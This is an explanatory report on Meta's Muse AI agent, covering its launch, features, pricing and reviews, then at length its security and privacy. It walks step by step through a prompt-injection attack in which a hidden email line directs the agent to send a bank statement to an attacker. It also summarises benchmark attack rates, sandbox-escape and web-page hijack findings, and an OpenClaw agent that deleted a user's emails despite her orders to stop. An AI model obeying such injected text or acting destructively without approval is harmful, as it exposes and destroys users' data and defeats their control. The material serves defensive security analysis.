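Code traces appeared at about the same time. On 7 May, TestingCatalog described a waiting list for Hatch and skills for research, shopping, scheduled tasks, and creating files, images and videos. On 24 August, The Information reported that Meta would launch Hatch within weeks. Meta launched it on 8 September, earlier than the end of the year, as the May report had suggested.

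### Did the OpenClaw trace lead to Muse?

Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, confirms that Hatch is Muse's name in the company's code. Any connection between Muse and the "OpenClaw agent" found in February is an inference.

The best argument for a connection is the timing. Meta's staff began using Muse in "early 2026". Steinberger adopted the name OpenClaw only on 30 January, so Meta must have added it to the code, or renamed an older entry, in the nine days before the reference was found in February. Somebody at Meta was therefore working on OpenClaw at roughly the time the company started on a similar agent.

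Muse's design also resembles OpenClaw's. It has skill files, scheduled jobs, long-term memory and a chat interface, and people can reach it through WhatsApp. The resemblance shows that Meta knew about OpenClaw, which Zuckerberg openly said, but it doesn't show that Muse contains OpenClaw's code, because other companies were copying the same ideas in 2026. Meta says it built Muse "from the ground up".

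Two details count against a direct connection between the February trace and Muse. The trace was in Meta AI, while Muse is a separate product with its own app. TestingCatalog also described a mode for using any model with one's own key, whereas Meta says Muse runs on Muse Spark. The trace may well have belonged to a short experiment that Meta abandoned in favour of Hatch, or the two projects may have had little to do with each other.

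### What Muse does

Users text Muse as they would another person, in its own app or in WhatsApp. They can name their agent, give it an avatar and choose how it writes, according to Axios. Unlike OpenClaw users, they don't need to leave a machine running at home, but they depend on Meta for the computer, the model and data storage.

The agent can answer email, manage a calendar, book travel and fill in forms on websites. It can also work towards a longer goal, such as a year of exercise or a new business, by drawing up a plan, doing parts of the work itself and changing the plan as circumstances change. Meta says Muse can negotiate, for example to sell a car for more money or lower a bill. Meta gives no figures on how often the agent gets a better price.

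Muse remembers details from earlier conversations and makes suggestions without being asked. In one of Meta's examples, it turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a shopping list and considers friends' diets when planning a dinner party. Meta has an advantage over OpenClaw here because it owns the apps where people save such videos.

Muse can also pay for purchases, which Meta AI's shopping mode could not do within the chat when that mode launched. It uses Link, a payment service from Stripe that creates a single-use card number. Link covers damaged or lost items and guarantees returns on eligible purchases. Meta promised to support a second payment service, Shop Pay, and the password manager 1Password.

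Other companies may refuse to deal with Muse. Axios reported that the restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, so a user who asks Muse to book a table could lose their Resy account.

### Prices

Muse is free for ordinary use, and heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month. Wang expected the free version to be enough for "the vast majority" of people and told Axios that subscriptions help cover the cost of computing. Muse has no advertising, but Meta was looking at ways to earn money from purchases.

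For its heaviest users, Muse's $20 plan is much cheaper than using OpenClaw with their own API key. The plan allows 500 million tokens a week, and someone who uses them all pays less than one cent per million. Putting that many tokens through Claude Sonnet would have cost $150 a week at the 2025 price of $0.30 per million, even if every token had come from the cache. The models differ, and few subscribers will use that much, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Meta subsidises those who do.

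The plans also limit how much a user can be charged. A badly written task in Muse can use up the week's allowance, but in OpenClaw it can keep adding charges until the user notices or reaches a spending limit.

### Countries and later additions

Only adults in the US could use Muse at launch, although Meta advertised the agent as "built for everyone", according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). It was available on iPhones, Android phones and the web, with support for Meta's glasses to follow. Canada was the first country outside the US to get it, followed by the UK in November.

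*Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026) reported that Muse reached the EU on 7 December. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) suggests using it to book a ski weekend in the French Alps or find handmade gifts at Berlin's Christmas markets. The app appeared in the German and Romanian app stores, among others, but iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026) said Meta had not confirmed which countries had full support, what subscriptions would cost there, or whether people throughout the EU could use Muse in WhatsApp. It also said Muse is not currently a core platform service under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places extra duties on the largest technology companies.

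Meta expanded Muse quickly in its first month, adding the Mac version and the programme for outside developers' connectors. Zuckerberg also presented a device called Muse Charm at Meta's Connect event on 23 September.

### Reviews and use

Reviewers agreed most about how easy Muse was to start using. After a few days of testing, Karissa Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, found "very little learning curve". Radochia liked that Muse did not start new users on an empty page, and recommended it as the first stop for people new to AI. Zuckerberg had complained about OpenClaw on these same points, so Meta seems to have achieved what it wanted here.

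Opinions differed more on whether people need such an agent, and TechRadar published both sides. *I gave Muse access to my personal data* concluded that personal agents would probably change the world. *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory* (Moore, 2026), published four days after the launch, dismissed Muse as the work of "people who don't do real work". Moore objects to the product's purpose, so a more reliable agent would not answer the objection.

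In October, The Week's *Muse* (2026) described the agent as a "genuinely impressive" helper. In late November, Jonathan Bell's *Extended musings on Meta Muse* (2026) placed it at the forefront of a "more immersive and intrusive" form of AI. The two descriptions are compatible because much of Muse's usefulness depends on how much it knows about its user.

Most of these reviewers were technology journalists, who are more willing than most people to connect their email to a new product. ABC News ended its launch report by asking whether people would actually use Muse. Muse's popularity can't be judged from good reviews, and it remains unclear without dated figures from Meta that separate people who tried the agent once from those who use it every week.

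## Security and privacy when an agent can use personal accounts

An agent with access to someone's email can do harm by mistake or because an attacker has misled it. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, with no attacker involved. In April, Meta's tests showed that attackers could mislead Muse Spark much more easily than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. Version 1.1 was far harder to mislead, and Meta designed Muse to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Researchers still found flaws in several of Muse's protections between September and November.

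### How one email can mislead an agent

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email. One message, from a stranger, looks like a routine question about an invoice. Further down is a line written for AI assistants, telling them to find the latest bank statement and send it to a certain address. The attack could go like this:

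1. The software fetches the new emails and adds them to the context, next to the user's request.
2. The model reads everything as one long text. It should treat the stranger's line as something to report, but nothing in the format guarantees this.
3. If the model obeys the line, it issues a tool call to search for the statement and another to send it.
4. The software carries out both, because they look like any other tool calls and the user has given the agent permission to read and send email.
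5. The model writes the summary. Unless the user checks the sent messages, they may never notice.

The attacker needs only the user's email address. There is no password to steal and no program to install.

Developers try to prevent this by training models to rank instructions by their source. Meta ranks its own policies first, then developer and user instructions, and finally emails, web pages and other retrieved content. On IHEval, a test of how well models follow such a ranking, Muse Spark scored 80.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 86.5%, yet attackers misled it far more often than Opus 4.6 in Meta's other tests. IHEval tests simple conflicts between instructions, so a high score doesn't reliably indicate that a model will resist a determined attacker.

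A successful injection can be hard to spot. In an example from Meta's tests, a user asked for the chemical name of a drug, and the assistant answered correctly. But a web page it had read contained a hidden instruction, so it also recommended checking the sources at an address the attacker supplied.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages

Prompt injection is most dangerous when an agent has access to private data, reads content from strangers and can send information out. Security researchers often call this combination the "lethal trifecta". To steal data this way, an attacker needs a way to reach the agent through untrusted content, private data worth stealing, and a way to get that data out.

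An email account holds years of private messages, accepts mail from anyone and can send mail to anyone. Read-only access prevents an agent from emailing private information to an attacker, but the agent can still leak it through a browser. A web address can contain text, so an agent that opens an address chosen by an attacker may send private information to the site's owner. Meta's tests included leaks of this kind.

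Engineers at Microsoft reached a similar view of incoming and outgoing channels while building their own agents. They concluded that "if the environment permits it, the agent will eventually do it", whether through malice or by accident, so they moved the agents' limits into software the agents cannot change.

Closing the way out does not prevent every kind of harm. An agent that can delete emails can destroy data without sending anything.

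### The deletion of Summer Yue's emails

Yue described her accident on X on 23 February 2026. She had asked an OpenClaw agent to sort her crowded inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages without asking, and continued even as she used her phone to order it to stop. She had to run to the Mac mini hosting the agent and shut down its processes.

Reports differ on what Yue lost. Axios wrote that the agent deleted files from her Mac, but Yue's post describes it "speedrun deleting your inbox". Willison reproduced the post with a description of her screenshots, in which the agent searches Gmail and plans to trash everything older than 15 February except messages on a keep list. In another screenshot, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, Yue tells the agent that it had been deleting her emails without approval. Krebs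 on Security (2026) also describes the mass deletion of email.

The evidence therefore suggests that the agent deleted emails, not files. The confusion may have arisen because the agent ran on a Mac mini. Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover them.

She had first tried the agent on a test inbox, where it worked well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, a summary of TechCrunch's report, reports that she believed her much larger real inbox had triggered compaction, the shortening of long conversations. Compaction can make OpenClaw lose an instruction given only in the chat.

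This is Yue's own diagnosis, but it fits OpenClaw's documentation. It also explains why weeks of testing on a small inbox did not reveal the problem, since one that small may never fill the context and trigger the failure.

Afterwards the agent admitted breaking the instruction, apologised and promised not to do it again. Such a promise has no effect on later conversations unless the software saves it, and even then the model could fail to follow it. It would have been safer to give the agent read-only access, or to have the software block every deletion until Yue pressed a button, because neither limit depends on the model remembering an instruction.

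Models can also get better at warning users before doing something risky. Meta measured this in July with its own test, SAVE-Bench, in which a coding agent meets hazards such as reckless instructions or destructive actions. Meta reported a safety score of 90.7% for Muse Spark 1.1, compared with 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.2% for GPT-5.5. On longer tasks, where a simulated user could answer questions, Muse Spark 1.1 still led but scored only 35.3%. These were programming tasks, so the results are weak evidence about email, but they suggest that users should not rely on a model's own caution in long tasks.

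### How often attackers misled Muse Spark

Two months after the accident, Yue was the contact person for Meta's safety report on Muse Spark. The report gives attack success rates for prompt injection, or how often an agent carried out the attacker's goal. In every test, the user was harmless and the attack came from content the agent read.

The AgentDojo test has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and shopping services. Researchers pair each task with a malicious goal, such as an unauthorised transfer. Meta replaced the test's fixed attacks with a second language model, which wrote hidden instructions and revised them based on the agent's responses.

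Search-PI is Meta's private test of attacks on agents that do web research. The attacker may want the agent to leak the user's details, recommend a harmful link, give a wrong answer or waste computing power. The attack sits in one place in the simple version but can appear in several at once in the complex version, for which Trajectory Labs, a specialist company, wrote the attacks.

The security company Gray Swan ran the third test, Agent Red Teaming (ART), with its own private collection of strong attacks.

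| Test | Attempts allowed | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1 | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| AgentDojo | 5 | 33.2% | 4.8% | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| Search-PI, simple | 1 | 22.2% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 27.1% |
| Search-PI, complex | 1 | 77.3% | 30.7% | 4.0% | 63.3% |
| ART | 1 | 6.7% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| ART | 10 | 31.8% | 9.4% | 2.2% | 9.4% |
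| ART | 100 | 66.6% | 32.5% | 21.7% | 45.5% |

Muse Spark had the worst results on AgentDojo and ART. The evidence is strong because Meta had no reason to exaggerate this weakness and Gray Swan found it independently. Web research was riskier than office work for most of the models. Meta suggests this is because the agent reads much more text, which gives an attacker more places to hide instructions.

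The tests measured the model without the filters and permissions of a finished product. Meta stated that attacks through connected tools did not apply to Meta AI, but a later passage of the report qualifies this. Meta AI did have some third-party integrations, which the report does not name, though their reach was narrower than the tests assumed. Their presence makes it somewhat more likely that some people still had a limited form of February's email and calendar connection in April.

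#### The effect of repeated attempts

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt had an independent 11.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty would succeed is 1 − 0.883^20, or about 92%. At GPT-5.4's rate of 2.0%, the chance would be 33%, and at Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 0.2%, about 4%.

Real attempts are not fully independent. If they were, at least one of five attempts on Muse Spark in AgentDojo would succeed 46% of the time, but Meta measured 33.2%. On ART, at least one of a hundred independent attempts would almost always succeed, but Gray Swan measured 66.6%. This is probably because attacks with some malicious goals nearly always fail while others succeed easily, so repeating a difficult attack adds little to its chance of success. The 92% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than a prediction.

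An attack that is unlikely to succeed against any one person can still be profitable when it is sent to many. An attacker who sends one email to each of 100,000 people and misleads 0.2% of their agents reaches 200 accounts.

#### Later models

By July, Meta AI and the new API had given the model more tools, and Meta acknowledged that the threat now applied to its products. Muse Spark 1.1 had improved a great deal.

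| Test | Attempts allowed | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| AgentDojo | 5 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 9.8% |
| ART | 1 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| ART | 100 | 23.8% | 30.8% | 9.6% | 45.5% |
| SWE-PI Agent | 1 | 24.2% | 51.5% | 1.5% | 91.9% |
| SWE-PI Agent | 5 | 68.2% | 97.7% | 8.3% | 99.5% |

Meta trains its models against automated attacks, so a low attack success rate on AgentDojo could partly reflect training on similar attacks. The drop on ART is better evidence of a real improvement because Gray Swan keeps its attacks private. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who makes twenty independent attempts has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once.

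The SWE-PI Agent test shows that a model's resistance to hidden instructions depends heavily on the setting. A coding agent works on real software projects, and an attacker hides instructions in the documentation to steal a secret key. Muse Spark 1.1 revealed the key in about a quarter of single attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model that resisted well. Meta concluded that a model's own resistance is not enough and advised developers to restrict an agent's tools, isolate its workspace and filter what it sends out.

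### How Muse limits the damage

Meta followed much the same advice when it built Muse. Sheasha writes that the company designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. The protections form a series of barriers between the agent and the outside world.

Each user's agent has its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which is the outermost layer of protection. An attacker who takes over one agent should not be able to reach another user's machine or Meta's internal systems.

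Within that machine, the agent works in an isolated cell with its own file system and network connection. The cell contains the agent's software, its tools and the user's working files. Even full administrator rights inside the cell give no special rights over the rest of the machine, where Meta keeps the security software and more sensitive data.

The credentials are outside the cell, so the agent never sees them. It works with surrogate tokens, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026). When the agent sends a request to Gmail, for example, Sentinel, the component that approves or blocks its actions, swaps in the real token as the request leaves the machine. An attacker who misleads the agent can't copy the real token and use it elsewhere. But the agent can still use the account, so the attacker could trick it into sending an email.

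Meta also runs separate models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as harmless and suspicious) outside the cell. They check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection, among other things. A stricter classifier catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Meta AI's filters against misuse had this problem in April. The added defences cut the model's compliance with harmful hacking requests from 2.4% to 0.5%, but in Thinking mode they raised refusals of harmless ones from 4.3% to 27.2%.

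Finally, Sentinel controls the agent's access to the internet and to connected services, and the agent can't override its decisions. In the bank statement example, Sentinel should block the email if the user has granted only read access. If the agent needs approval to send email, the user sees a request to write to an unknown address and can refuse it. If the user has already authorised such emails, the message may go out without another request for approval.

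Several imperfect barriers can work well together. Suppose the model follows 1% of hidden instructions, the classifiers miss 20% of those cases, and the user wrongly approves half of the rest. If these failures are independent, one attack in a thousand succeeds. But a carefully written attack may get past all three, and the calculation doesn't include bugs that let an attacker bypass a barrier.

#### Approval fatigue

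Asking the user for permission is a weak protection if it happens too often. Anthropic found that people using its programming agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests. Most requests are probably reasonable, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew, which is more worrying. Someone who reads only one request in five will probably stop no more than about a fifth of the bad ones.

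Meta's executives told Axios they were aware of this problem. Muse asks for approval of sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks continue once the user has authorised them. Users are therefore more likely to give each request proper attention, but Meta has to judge correctly which actions are low-risk. For example, forwarding an email could be trivial or disastrous, depending on its contents.

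Anthropic responded to the same problem by automating the safer approvals and relying more on containment, which limits what the agent can do. Containment still works when the user is tired, but it can't stop a harmful action that the agent's permissions allow, so the two methods complement each other.

### The bug bounty

A bug bounty pays outside researchers to report security flaws. Meta had run a private bug bounty for Muse and opened it to everyone at the launch. It pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, with a limit of $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

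The highest reward is for an escape from the virtual machine that reaches Meta's production systems. An injection normally endangers one person's data, while an escape could expose many people's. The size of the rewards suggests that Meta takes both risks seriously, but not that few flaws remain. It also gives anyone who finds a flaw a reason to report it instead of selling it.

### Flaws in Muse from September to November

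The public learned only in October of security problems that began before the launch. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, cited internal documents and an anonymous source at Meta in reporting that the company's engineers had found several weaknesses in the isolation of Muse's virtual machines. At least one could have allowed an ordinary user to reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. The matter reached Zuckerberg, and several teams worked nights and weekends on fixes.

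In an internal post, three Meta executives wrote that the work to strengthen Muse began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Some of it therefore seems to have continued after people had begun using Muse. Koebler's source called the results "half-baked protections" and claimed that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. The post supports the account of a rushed effort, but the prediction of a breach is one employee's report of colleagues' opinions. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private".

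On 21 September, Patrick Wardle, a security researcher and founder of the Objective-See Foundation, disclosed a flaw in Muse's new Mac app that let malicious software already running on the user's Mac take control of the agent. Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Wardle demonstrated this by obtaining the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix.

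David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs stressed that nobody could exploit the flaw remotely. Wardle agreed that an attacker first had to run something on the Mac, but pointed out that a common trick could persuade the user to run it. The flaw was in the app and did not break the cloud machine's protections, but an attacker who controls the app doesn't need to break them.

A few days later The Information reported another flaw, which an outside researcher had found through the bug bounty. The Express Tribune's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) carries Reuters' account. According to an internal incident report, an attacker could have reached a user's virtual machine, including emails and files. Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of five severity levels. It was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse,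 which may help people decide what to connect but does not remove the flaw. Reuters did not report whether Meta had fixed the flaw, and Meta did not immediately reply to Reuters.

Privacy can also fail without an attack. On 20 October, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* that Muse was exposing sensitive chat logs to the public and that finding them required no hacking skill. Isolating machines from one another offers little protection against such exposure.

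On 20 November, the security company NebuSec gave the most serious public demonstration, showing that one malicious web page could let an attacker take over the agent. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the researchers stole conversations and took over the cloud machine. KIberblick's *Meta Muse: Eine Webseite kaperte den Agenten* (2026), a German report based on NebuSec's publication, adds that they could read and alter the agent's memories and eventually reached the credential store.

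No approval request appeared while the conversations and memories left the machine. NebuSec had combined three weaknesses to get past barriers that were supposed to hold even if an attacker controlled the agent. The injection tests are therefore limited evidence of Muse's safety, because a model that resists nearly every hidden instruction does not protect against a bug in the software around it.

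NebuSec tested the attack in a laboratory. It said the attack had affected no real users and that Meta had fixed all the flaws before publication. Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes when KIberblick published its report two days later.

These disclosures do not show that Muse is less secure than its rivals, because the agent was new and popular and the large rewards encouraged researchers to examine it. The rapid fix to the Mac app is a good sign. But several of the flaws concerned boundaries that Meta had presented as protection against a misled agent, so a cautious user has reason to connect few accounts and grant read-only access where that is enough.

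### What Meta may do with users' data

Even if the agent were perfectly secure, Meta itself might still be able to see some of a user's data. Each user's virtual machine is private, but it runs on Meta's hardware, and some data has to leave it because the language model runs elsewhere. Sheasha writes that Muse sends out limited data for the model and for telemetry (reports on how the software is working).

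By default, Meta can use the queries that people send to its models through Muse. Users can turn this off, and Axios noted that Muse offers more privacy options than Meta's earlier AI products. An opt-out protects fewer people than an opt-in would, since many never change the default. It also isn't available to the friends and colleagues whose emails Muse reads, only to the person using the agent.

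A promise to keep adverts out of Muse does not rule out using Muse data for Meta's adverts elsewhere. Meta already uses conversations with Meta AI for those adverts, but the same rules may not apply to Muse.

Meta has also promised a confidential version, in which the company could not see what happens inside the user's virtual workspace. In September it was aiming for a release by the end of 2026. How well this protects the user's privacy will depend on whether it also covers the computers that run the language model, because they have to process the text of the user's emails. The confidential version would not stop prompt injection. A misled agent could still read a private email and send it to an attacker, and Meta would be less able to notice.

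An agent can also reveal too much without being attacked. In April Meta ran CIMemories, which tests whether a model shares personal details only where appropriate. A doctor may need to know about an illness, for example, but a landlord does not. Over five attempts, Muse Spark disclosed 78.3% of the details in at least one inappropriate context. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed 82.9%, although it resisted prompt injection best, and GPT-5.4 disclosed only 5.1%. The measure is deliberately strict because it counts a detail as disclosed after a single inappropriate use, but an agent that writes many emails for its user has many opportunities to make that mistake.

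Staff can also connect Muse to their work email and other business services. Each user has a record of the agent's actions, but Columbus found no central console where a company could see what the agent had accessed. Some companies monitor the permissions that employees grant through OAuth, but this monitoring does not show an API key that an employee gives to Muse. To find the key, the security team would have to check the records of the service that issued it.
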